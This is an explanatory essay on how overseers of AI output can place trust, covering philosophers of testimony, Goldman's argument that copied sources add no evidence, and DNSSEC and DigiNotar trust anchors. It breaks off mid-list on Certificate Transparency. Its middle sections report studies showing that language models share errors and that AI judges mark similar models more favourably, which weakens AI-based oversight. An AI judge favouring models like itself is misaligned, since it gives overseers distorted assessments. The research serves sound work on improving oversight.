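Expert agreement is hard for a novice to evaluate. A novice can easily learn that nearly all climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet, but contrarians reply that the scientists are guilty of groupthink. To answer them, the novice would have to judge whether the scientists depend on one another too much, and some dependence is normal in science. For example, a biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and drops a line of research because colleagues have abandoned it. The proper amount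 of deference differs between fields and even between subfields, so Levy thinks that recognising it takes training in the field. Citation counts are open to the same objection, since researchers tend to cite people their community already takes seriously. Arguments are also an unreliable guide to expertise, because a well-prepared industry advocate will outshine a genuine expert who debates poorly.

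Levy concludes that people use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. The new sources therefore tend to be good or bad depending on the ones people started with. Trying to use the criteria more deeply resembles what philosophers call *epistemic trespassing*, in which experts make confident judgments about fields other than their own.

This objection is stronger when sources have degraded. An overseer checking whether an expert is sound will probably look the person up, read what the encyclopedia says about the topic, and see who cites the work. Each step relies on a source that may contain false material. The overseer could apply all five criteria carefully and still end up with an expert who agrees with those sources' errors.

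Levy advises giving up on the novice's problem and promoting better epistemic trust instead. For oversight, this suggests putting less effort into training each overseer to pick experts and more into the sources that overseers trust from the start. Somebody still has to decide which sources deserve that effort, and that person faces Goldman's question again, though with more time and better advice than an overseer has during a task.

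The objection is probably too strong as a general claim. Levy concedes that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony, and an overseer who rejects even a third of the bad sources is better off than one who rejects none. The objection also seems weaker against track records than against agreement, at least where anyone can see the outcome.

### Trust, reliance and responsibility

People can rely on a source without trusting it. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, gives the example of a client who can rely on a tax return from a slapdash adviser because the adviser's boss audits all his work. People who fail someone's trust betray it, whereas a device that fails only disappoints its user, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. Pritchard also borrows Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires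 it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but they may feel betrayed when they learn that she never believed what she taught.

An overseer who only wants to know whether a claim is correct might be content with reliance. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that science needs trust as well, and that AI doesn't fit the accepted account of how science gets it. The argument has five steps:

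1. Scientists depend on work by colleagues that they can't check, often because they lack the expertise.
2. Such dependence is acceptable only if they can trust those colleagues to be honest and careful. Peer review and good documentation limit the need for trust but don't remove it, because reviewers must be honest too.
3. Only an agent who can take responsibility for its actions is a suitable object of this trust.
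4. Scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand if someone trustworthy does understand it and takes responsibility for it.
5. Many AI applications work in ways that no human can fully follow, so nobody is in a position to play that part.

If Koskinen is right, scientists now depend on systems they can't trust, and no colleague can stand in for those systems.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, rejects the fourth step, using AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, as a counterexample. Nobody can say everything its network learned in training, yet scientists rely on its predictions, and Ortmann thinks they are right to. Relying on an opaque system is acceptable if trustworthy researchers have tested it adequately and the results are compelling evidence that it is reliable in the given context. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone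 knew how it worked, because they could observe its effects.

The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Ortmann still requires accountable people, though they answer for the testing of an instrument rather than for how it works. The remaining dispute is over how widely their assurances apply. An engineer who understands an instrument can often predict when it will fail, whereas someone who has only tested it can vouch for it only in conditions like those of the test. If researchers had used only English-language medical papers to test a tool for spotting invented references, nobody could yet vouch for the tool on French court rulings.

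This limit matters for AlphaFold because most users want a structure that no laboratory has measured. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) notes that the system generates predictions that nobody has tested empirically, and that it doesn't reveal the principles behind its success. The paper nonetheless counts AlphaFold's output as scientific knowledge, and accepts that such knowledge can be strongly opaque. Duede also accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning models, but argues that the basis for believing them reliable is new to philosophy.

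### Answers that could easily have been false

Pritchard argues against reliance itself, in two parts. The first concerns trust between persons. An informant who deserves that trust presents what they believe to be true, and Pritchard holds that generative AI neither understands nor believes anything it produces. Pritchard acknowledges that philosophers and computer scientists dispute this claim, but the second part of the argument doesn't depend on it.

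1. Trusting a source involves relying on it.
2. Relying on something is appropriate only if the desired outcome is *safe*, which means that it could not easily have failed to occur.
3. A high success rate does not guarantee safety.
4. Generative AI usually gives true answers, but it could easily have given false ones.
5. Its answers are therefore unsafe. Since knowledge also requires safety, someone whose only basis for a belief is the word of a generative AI system does not gain knowledge.

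Pritchard supports the third step with the example of a lottery. A man who concludes from the odds alone that his ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but he doesn't know it, because he would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. A woman who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because the newspaper takes care to print the right numbers. Another example is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a flaw that brings it close to failing on every jump.

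For the fourth step, Pritchard points to systems that invent facts and sources, and says these errors reveal what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". People who make mistakes are usually trying to be accurate, while a generative system has learned to imitate good answers, most of which happen to be true. Pritchard also notes that tiny changes to an image can ruin a system's description of it, though the citation for this is from 2019, several generations of models ago. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), on the philosophy blog Crooked Timber, argues similarly that a mathematical answer is fragile without steps that people can review, and that at the research frontier somebody very skilled has to check it.

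The parachute is a weak example, because a 1% chance of death is too high whatever its cause. Safety matters to an overseer for a more practical reason: people measure a success rate under past conditions, and near-failures warn that the rate may drop when conditions change. Magnus points out that chatbots' accuracy shifts with the version, the topic and the wording, which suggests that this happens often. But that variation is also a reason not to call generative AI unsafe as a whole. A model looks safe on the capital of France if it answers correctly however a user phrases the question, but not on the page number of an obscure article if it gives a different one each time.

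#### A system that checks before it answers

Pritchard accepts that people can gain knowledge from generative AI if they check its output. The argument is harder to apply when the system does the checking instead of its users.

A hypothetical model answers 10,000 questions and gets 9,500 right. A checking step then releases 99% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones, so users receive 9,405 right answers and 10 wrong ones, an error rate of about 0.1%. By Pritchard's third step, this high success rate doesn't settle whether the answers are safe, which depends on how the check works.

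Suppose the answers are citations and the check looks up each one in an accurate catalogue. The model could easily have invented a paper, but then the lookup would have failed and the user would not have seen the citation. The catalogue is a backup, like the reserve parachute that makes a jump safe in Pritchard's example. Like the newspaper reader, a user who checks nothing can therefore know that the cited paper exists.

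Now suppose the check is the same model rereading its own answer. Whatever led it to invent the paper may easily lead it to accept the paper as real. Or suppose the catalogue has picked up the kinds of invented titles that models tend to produce. The lookup would then miss the errors that are most important to catch. All three arrangements could have shown the same 0.1% error rate on last month's questions.

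Pritchard's conclusion can therefore be true of a model but false of a system built around it. The user can safely rely only on the check and whatever it consults, and only for what the check tests. For example, a lookup makes it safe to believe that a cited paper exists, but not that it supports the sentence that cites it. Overseers can test a check by giving it known errors in many different wordings and seeing which ones it misses.

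### What each account requires of an anchor

The accounts make different demands on an anchor such as the step of consulting a catalogue.

| Account | What it requires | Applied to the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Hardwig | The chain of reasons ends with someone who has the evidence | Somebody has seen the paper behind each entry |
| Burge | The overseer has no reason for doubt that outweighs the default | The overseer knows of no serious contamination |
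| Goldman | An outsider can find reasons to prefer this source to its rivals | The overseer can look up its record with real and invented titles |
| Levy | The overseer's existing trust is already well placed | People who know the field chose the catalogue beforehand |
| Koskinen | A responsible person understands the source and answers for it | Its managers can explain how each entry got in |
| Ortmann | Trustworthy people have tested the source for this use | Someone has measured how often it lists invented papers in this field |
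| Pritchard | The source could not easily have been wrong | An invented title can't gain an entry just because papers cite it |

Burge's requirement is the easiest to meet, since an overseer can meet it just by being ignorant. Google Scholar has entries for papers that don't exist. These entries fail both Hardwig's and Pritchard's tests, but on Burge's account an overseer who doesn't know how they arise would be entitled to believe them, so meeting Burge's requirement may be worth little. Koskinen's and Ortmann's requirements are more useful in practice, because an institution can meet them on the overseer's behalf by publishing the rules for adding entries and by testing the catalogue with titles it knows are invented.

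## Why many agreeing sources may count as one

An overseer who doubts a source will often look for a second one, for example by checking a chatbot's answer against a web page or another chatbot. If the two sources agree, the claim seems better supported, but how much support the second source adds depends on why they agree. Each may have responded to the truth, one may have copied the other, or both may have made the same mistake. Two sources are *conditionally independent* if they agree only because each responds to the truth.

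### Goldman's argument

Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more by asking them. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people who all accepted it uncritically is no more informative than hearing it from one of them. The proof uses the likelihood ratio. Let H be a claim, and X and Y two sources that might assert it.

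1. When X asserts H, the likelihood ratio is P(X | H) / P(X | not-H), where P(X | H) is the probability that X asserts H if H is true.
2. When Y asserts H too, the overseer needs the ratio for both assertions together, P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H).
3. By the rules of probability, the joint ratio equals X's own ratio multiplied by P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H).
4. The overseer has already counted X's ratio. Y therefore adds evidence for H only if the other factor is greater than 1, which means that Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when H is false.

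Goldman calls Y a *non-discriminating reflector* of X if Y is equally likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong. Y may follow X every time or only 40% of the time. In both cases, Y's agreement adds nothing to the evidence from X, however reliable Y is.

Suppose an overseer gives H a 50% chance, and X asserts H with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. X's assertion has a ratio of 4 and raises the overseer's confidence to 80%. The effect of a second assertion depends on the kind of source it comes from:

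| Second source | Agrees with X if H is true | Agrees with X if H is false | Factor added | Confidence in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent, as good as X | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 94% |
| Partly independent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 86% |
| Copier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

The partly independent source agrees with X more often than the fully independent one does, but its agreement is much weaker evidence. Disagreement from either source, however, lowers confidence by the same amount. If the partly independent source fails to back X, the factor is 0.1/0.4, or a quarter, and confidence drops from 80% to 50%. For the fully independent source, the factor is 0.2/0.8, which is also a quarter. An overseer with a partly independent second source should therefore give more weight to its disagreement than to its agreement.

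A few independent sources can also outweigh a majority that copies a single source. If five pages that all copy X assert H, and two independent sources of the same quality deny it, the odds of H are 4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 to 4. The overseer should give H only a 20% chance.

Goldman reports a reply by the philosopher John Pollock, who suggested that people may treat sources as independent until they have evidence against it. Overseers have such evidence about web pages, which often repeat one another and can fall into circular sourcing, and about language models, whose shared errors researchers have measured.

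### Agreement without copying

Sources can be dependent even if none has heard of the others. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two methods for telling the sex of a chicken, each right 90% of the time. Dawn judges by how the bird moves its head. Millions of other people judge by how it struts, and many of them discovered that method on their own. If nobody ever misapplies a method, and Dawn says a chicken is female while the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two sexes equally likely. The millions count as one source because anyone who knew one of their verdicts could have predicted the rest.

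Under Barnett's general test, a second person's belief is completely dependent on a first person's if someone could have been certain in advance that the second would reach it, given that the first did. For language models, similar training could serve as the shared method. Two companies that never exchange code may still build models that misread a question in the same way.

Imperfect copying doesn't create independence either. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad copies Beth's exam answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes down the opposite. Chad is right more often than not and sometimes disagrees with Beth, but his answer is worthless to anyone who has seen hers, because whether they differ depends only on the die. The same is true of a web page that paraphrases another and introduces random mistakes. But a copier who checks the answers does add evidence. If Chad instead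 catches half of Beth's mistakes and leaves her correct answers alone, he agrees with probability 1 when she is right and 0.5 when she is wrong. The factor is then 2, so his agreement would raise the 80% in the earlier example to 89%.

### Coady's objection

David Coady denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. In *When experts disagree* (2007), he argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with the example of a weather forecaster. Sensible people who know the forecaster's record believe the forecast without checking it. They may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters, so their trust in this one is a reason to believe the forecast. Alexandra (2014), who reviewed Coady's later book, finds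 this persuasive for climate science, because even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for their view of global warming, they would be well placed to know which colleagues deserve that trust.

An example shows where the extra evidence comes from. Suppose an overseer thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good, with the same 0.8 and 0.2 as X, or no better than a coin toss. A forecast of rain then raises the chance of rain from 50% to only 65%. The overseer then learns that a neighbour, who believes good forecasters and ignores bad ones, also expects rain. The forecaster must therefore be good, so the chance of rain is 80%.

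The neighbour copied the forecast but still passes Goldman's test, so the objection doesn't refute Goldman's inequality. Good forecasters are right more often, so when the forecaster predicts rain, the neighbour agrees with probability 0.62 if it is going to rain and 0.29 if it isn't. Coady is right that an overseer can't conclude that Y's agreement is worthless just because Y copied X. The overseer also has to know whether Y would have copied a worse source.

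The gain is limited, however. A second neighbour who judges forecasters the same way adds nothing, and however many such neighbours agree, the chance of rain cannot rise above 80%, because all they know about the weather is what the forecaster told them. Barnett adds that the gain comes from the neighbour's vetting of the forecaster, not from their agreement. An overseer who already knew that the neighbour approved of the forecaster would learn nothing from hearing that the neighbour expects rain.

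Coady also extends the defence to rumours, arguing that people tend to pass on only what they find plausible, so many people have judged a widespread rumour to be plausible. Alexandra objects that people often find a claim plausible because it fits their other false beliefs. Workplace rumours do tend to be accurate, but the listeners there have a stake in the truth, some have relevant information, and everyone knows who is unreliable. A website that automatically rewrites popular articles meets none of these conditions. An editor who rejects poorly sourced claims may meet some of them, so a claim that survives in a well-watched encyclopedia article has somewhat more support than its cited source alone provides.

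### How often language models make the same mistake

Checking one AI system with another is useful to the extent that the second is right where the first is wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. HuggingFace's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, the figures were 42% and 13%.

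Shared training may not explain all of the excess agreement, because some wrong answers may tempt any reader, human or machine. Either way, the agreement will mislead an overseer.

After controlling for other characteristics such as accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but only by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on HuggingFace. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

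Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Their metric, CAPA, takes the observed agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected of independent models with the same accuracy, and divides by the most that the difference could be:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of 0 means that the models are no more alike than expected from their accuracy. The metric counts two models as disagreeing when they make different mistakes on the same question, and it accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

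Goel and colleagues also tested how similarity between models affects oversight. Nine models judged free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of that reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after controlling for it. In one case, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. The study shows only a correlation. To prove that similarity causes the favouritism, researchers would need to make a model less similar without making it worse, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

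#### Newer models and panels of judges

The models in both 2025 studies are old, but newer ones shared even more of their errors in at least one test. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

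These figures give a rough value for Goldman's factor. If each judge has an error rate of 8%, the second is wrong on about 62% of the pairs the first gets wrong and agrees with about 97% of the first's correct choices. The factor is 0.97/0.62, or about 1.6, close to that of the partly independent source in the table. When two of these judges agree, they are right about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for one judge alone. Two independent judges of the same accuracy would be right 99% of the time when they agreed.

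For larger panels, researchers often estimate how many independent votes the panel is worth. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, the effective number of votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli compared their verdicts on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people for each item.

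| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five small open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, even a thousand judges would count as fewer than 2.6 independent votes. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

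The effective number doesn't measure a panel's accuracy. The GPT, Claude and Grok panel had the fewest effective votes in the table, but its majority was right on 93.3% of the pairs, ahead of the mixed panel's 91.5%. A few good judges that share their errors can beat a larger, more varied group that includes weak ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows a similar effect on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

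#### Where agreement still helps

Models differ considerably from one another. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that any two models gave different answers to between 16% and 76% of the questions in one large test. Agreement among several good models can also be strong evidence on some tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, and were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions.

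One of those six was a chemistry problem on which all four models answered 1,900 kilojoules per mole. The answer key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram, the same quantity in another unit. Some of what researchers count as shared error is therefore a shared convention that differs from the key's. Kohli's results probably include similar cases, because a third of the items were those on which people disagreed most. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models that classified pupils' mistakes in mathematics agreed with one another more closely than with the human consensus, scoring 0.76–0.78 against 0.52–0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The models may have been wrong, or may have understood the categories differently. Either way, adding a fourth model would not have given an overseer the human classification.

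Nobody has established why models make similar errors. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping web training data and similar training methods. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. It lists several possible causes, including unstated marking conventions and a habit of reading instructions literally, but its data could not separate them.

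### Estimating dependence

An overseer can estimate Goldman's factor directly, given a set of questions with trusted answers:

1. Have both models answer every question separately.
2. Among the questions that the first model got right, count how often the second gave the same answer.
3. Among those that the first got wrong, count how often the second gave the same wrong answer.
4. Divide the first rate by the second.

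Finding enough errors is the hard part. If the first model is right 92% of the time, 100 questions will produce only about eight mistakes. To estimate how often the second model agrees with such mistakes, to within ten percentage points, an overseer would need about 90 of them, and so more than 1,100 questions. The questions should also resemble the work being overseen, since the science and mathematics results above came from the same four models. Planting false answers for the second model to check takes less work, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the first model's own.

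For web pages there is usually no such test, so the overseer has to ask how each page got the claim. Goldman describes two ways a second source can add evidence. Its author may have reached the claim without relying on the first source, like a second eyewitness or a laboratory that ran its own experiment. Or the author may have read the first source, looked for objections to it, and found that they failed. Pages that offer neither, and share wording or an odd mistake, probably have a common origin. Shared mistakes can also reveal hidden links between models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

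A chatbot's summary needs the same scrutiny. In another of Barnett's cases, Dawn asks three friends a question and adopts the most common answer. She may be more reliable than any one of them, but someone who has already heard all three learns nothing from her. Similarly, an overseer who has read three pages learns nothing from a chatbot that searches the same three.

### Making a second source more independent

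The evidence for the obvious remedy, buying a model from another company, is weak. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among Google's own models (0.40). *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that an auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the judge it was meant to replace. The benefit was largest (10 percentage points) where the two models' errors differed most and smallest (3 points) where their errors were most alike, but with only six arrangements this pattern is suggestive at best. Overseers would do better to choose a second model based on its measured errors than on which company made it.

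In tests by Hossain and colleagues, pairing a leading model with a weaker one did reduce dependence, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the two kinds. The weaker model makes many more mistakes of its own, so its vote shouldn't count equally. It may be more useful for flagging disputed cases for a person to review. More sophisticated ways of counting votes help less. In Kohli's tests, standard weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers.

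A larger change is to give the second checker different evidence, for instance by having it look up a citation in an accurate catalogue instead of judging from memory. This is Goldman's first route, because the lookup doesn't rely on whatever misled the first model.

People can supply independence too, if they form their own view first. Kohli estimated that human annotators amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models on the same tasks. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, gives the example of a doctor who sets aside a colleague's diagnosis when giving a second opinion and works only from the symptoms and test results. The doctor may well believe the colleague, but the patient gains more from a judgment that the colleague didn't influence. Overseers can do the same by recording their own verdict before they see the AI's, and by not showing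 a second model the first model's answer.

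## How computer security limits and replaces its trust anchors

An overseer must start from something they already accept, no matter how many independent sources they compare. Engineers face the same problem when a program must check whether a website or software update comes from its apparent source. The program starts from an explicit list of trust anchors stored on the device. Engineers have also had to work out what each anchor may be used to verify, how to replace it, and how to remove it if it fails.

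### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. To sign a message, a program reduces it to a short number called a *hash*, which changes unpredictably if anyone alters even one letter. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.

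In a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7.

1. The message has a hash of 4. The owner computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. This is the signature.
2. A reader computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the message's hash, so the signature is valid.
3. If someone had changed the message so that its hash was 5, the reader would still get 4, and the check would fail.

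Anyone could work out this private key because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers with 600 or more digits, which nobody has a practical way to factor.

The check is only as good as the reader's copy of the public key. An impostor could send a forged message together with a public key of their own, and the signature would pass. A *certificate* is meant to prevent this. It is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, such as a web address, and organisations called certificate authorities issue it. When a user opens example.org, a typical connection goes as follows:

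1. The site's server sends a certificate that links the name example.org to a public key. It also sends an intermediate certificate, which contains the public key of the authority that signed the first one.
2. The browser checks that the name matches the address the user asked for and that the certificate hasn't expired.
3. It uses the public key in the intermediate certificate to check the signature on the site's certificate.
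4. A root authority signed the intermediate certificate. The browser finds that authority's root certificate in a list already stored on the device, and uses its public key to check this second signature.
5. The server signs some data from the current connection, which shows that it holds the private key and hasn't just copied someone else's certificate.

The chain of certificates ends at the root certificate, which its owner signs with the root's own key. Anyone can sign their own certificate this way, so the signature is no reason to trust the root.

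### Assumed trust and limited scope

The root certificate in this example is a trust anchor. *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (RFC 6024; Reddy and Wallace, 2010) states that a trust anchor "represents an authoritative entity via a public key and associated data". Programs use the key to check signatures. The associated data limit the kinds of information for which the entity counts as an authority.

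Reddy and Wallace describe the keys of trust anchors as "configured" or "accepted", but in either case a program assumes that the anchors are trustworthy. It accepts any other key only if a chain of certificates connects that key to an anchor, and nothing in the chain supports the anchor itself. A person can look for support elsewhere, for example by comparing the hash of a root certificate with a copy from an authoritative source. Few users do this, since anchors usually arrive with the operating system or the browser. Each device has its own list of anchors, so a certificate that passes on one device may fail on another.

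The associated data matter because an authority may be reliable about only one thing. Reddy and Wallace give the example of a timestamp authority, which certifies when a document existed. If its key is in a list that several programs share, one of them may use it to approve certificates, even though the authority was trusted only for timestamps. To avoid this, engineers used to keep a separate list for each purpose. The associated data can instead restrict an anchor to certain names, policies or uses. A device could accept an authority's signatures only for addresses that end in .nl. Administrators can accidentally undo these limits. If one organisation accepts another's certificates under restrictions, and an administrator then installs the second organisation's key as an anchor, programs can bypass the restrictions.

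### Replacing the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.org into a server's numeric address. Servers called resolvers look up names for users, starting from the root zone, which records who runs .org and every other top-level domain. A security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures. A signature from the root confirms the key of .org, and a signature from .org confirms the key of example.org, so a resolver needs only the root key as its trust anchor. ICANN, which coordinates the naming system, manages that key.

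Keys need replacing because an attacker has more time to break one that stays in use. But as APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) points out, nothing above the root can vouch for a new root key. The old key therefore has to introduce the new one:

1. The operator publishes the new key beside the old one, in a list signed with the old key.
2. A resolver that follows the automatic procedure, RFC 5011, sees the new key and waits 30 days, or longer if resolvers may store the list for more than 30 days.
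3. If the new key is still in the validly signed list after that, the resolver adds it to its trust anchors and accepts both keys.
4. The operator starts signing with the new key and stops signing with the old one.
5. Some months later, the operator marks the old key as revoked, and resolvers drop it.

The wait applies only to new keys, since revocation takes effect immediately, and it protects against the misuse of stolen keys. In a draft of the procedure, StJohns (2006) noted that someone who had obtained an existing key could use it to add data that resolvers would accept as valid. With the wait, a thief who introduced a false key would have to keep showing it to a resolver for the whole period, because a genuine list without that key would cancel the wait.

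ICANN has replaced the root key twice. The dates for the second replacement come from *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, a page by IANA, the ICANN-run body that handles the keys.

| Step | First replacement | Second replacement |
|---|---|---|
| New key appears in the root zone | July 2017 | 11 January 2025 |
| Resolvers begin to accept it after 30 days | August 2017 | 10 February 2025 |
| New key starts signing | 11 October 2018 (planned for 2017) | 11 October 2026 |
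| Revocation of the old key | 11 January 2019 | 11 January 2027 (planned) |
| Removal of the old key | 22 March 2019 | 22 March 2027 (planned) |

#### The delay of 2017

ICANN postponed the first switch two weeks before it was due. A resolver without the new key could not have validated any answer, so its users would have lost access to websites. A reporting method introduced that April let resolvers tell the root servers which keys they accepted. About 12,000 addresses sent such reports in September. About 5% of them listed only the old key, and on any given day the share was 6–8% (Larson, 2017, *Root KSK roll delayed*). Some operators may have believed they were ready because they had turned on automatic updates, not knowing that a fault had stopped the updates from working.

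To find out why, ICANN tried to contact the operators of 500 affected addresses and got answers for about 20% (Larson, 2017, *Update on root KSK roll project for December 2017*). Of those addresses, 60% were in ranges of temporary addresses, such as those of home routers, and about 25% were passing on reports from another resolver that ICANN couldn't identify. The reports also didn't show how many people used each resolver, and some resolvers reported keys that had never been used at the root (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*).

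The switch went ahead on 11 October 2018. Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption. According to APNIC Labs, 4% of reporting sources still didn't accept the new key at the end of that month, but ICANN had heard of only two internet providers with possibly related outages. By then, at least, the reports greatly overstated the danger. The extra year may still have prevented some failures, because ICANN and Verisign, which maintains the root zone, used it to reach developers whose software lacked the new key.

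#### The switch of October 2026

ICANN intended to replace the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted the in-person ceremonies at which staff and outside representatives handle it. Staff generated a successor in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware protecting it was going out of support. They generated the present key in April 2024. For the 20 months between the end of the 30-day wait and the switch, resolvers could accept both keys. The overlap also gave ICANN a spare key, which it could have switched to early if the old one had been in danger.

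Measurements of readiness disagreed again. Wessels and Arends found in July 2026 that more than 95% of reporting resolvers accepted the new key. APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, had tested users' connections in April and could confirm acceptance for under 20% of the users whose resolvers validate signatures. The test relied on an error message that often makes a user's device ask another resolver, so it could miss an unprepared resolver or make a prepared one look unprepared. APNIC concluded that it couldn't tell from its data how many users were at risk.

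JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, reports ICANN's 15 October announcement that the switch to the new KSK had gone as planned. ICANN had received reports that some systems were affected and was assessing them. JPRS doesn't say how many systems or users were affected, so the notice supports the claim that nothing failed on a large scale but doesn't rule out smaller failures.

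Resolvers can still accept the old key until its revocation in January. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the old key's deletion for 29 April 2027 and the creation of the next key for the following day. Some resolvers will probably keep accepting the old key after its revocation, because in July 2026 about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still accepted the original root key, seven years after it was revoked.

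### DigiNotar

A planned replacement depends on the old anchor still being sound. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, lost control of its keys in the summer of 2011. An intruder used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates, including one that covered Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and didn't warn the public.

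Someone then used that certificate against people in Iran. An attacker who controls part of a network can redirect users to a server that impersonates Gmail, but the browser would normally warn them. This server's certificate had a valid signature from an authority that every major browser accepted, so it passed every step of the browser's check. The attacker could read the traffic, including passwords and email, and pass it on to Google so that everything seemed to work. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the intrusion for the Dutch government, found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false certificate.

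An Iranian user of Google's Chrome browser exposed the attack in late August by asking about a certificate warning on a Google help forum. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that could vouch for Google's own sites, and DigiNotar's wasn't among them. Other browsers had only the certificate chain to check, and the fraudulent chain looked as valid as a genuine one. Chrome could detect the fraud because its list came from outside the chain.

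DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate on 29 August. That wasn't enough, because the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's records and investigators found traces of certificates they couldn't identify. An authority normally revokes a certificate by listing its serial number, so it can't revoke one it doesn't know about. DigiNotar therefore reversed its rule and began to report every unknown serial number as revoked. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trust anchors.

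The removal also disabled legitimate certificates, including those of many Dutch government websites, which had to find replacements quickly. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request. The government took over DigiNotar's operations in early September, and the company was bankrupt before the end of the month.

Restricting which addresses DigiNotar could vouch for would have limited the damage. Browsers let almost any authority on their lists vouch for any address, so an intruder who wanted to impersonate Google could choose the weakest authority. If browsers had accepted DigiNotar only for Dutch addresses, they would have rejected its certificate for google.com.

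### Certificate Transparency

Google learned of the false certificate weeks after its creation, and only because a user asked about a warning. Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can see which certificates an authority has issued. It works in four steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to several logs, run by different organisations.
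2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate to the public record, usually within 24 hours.
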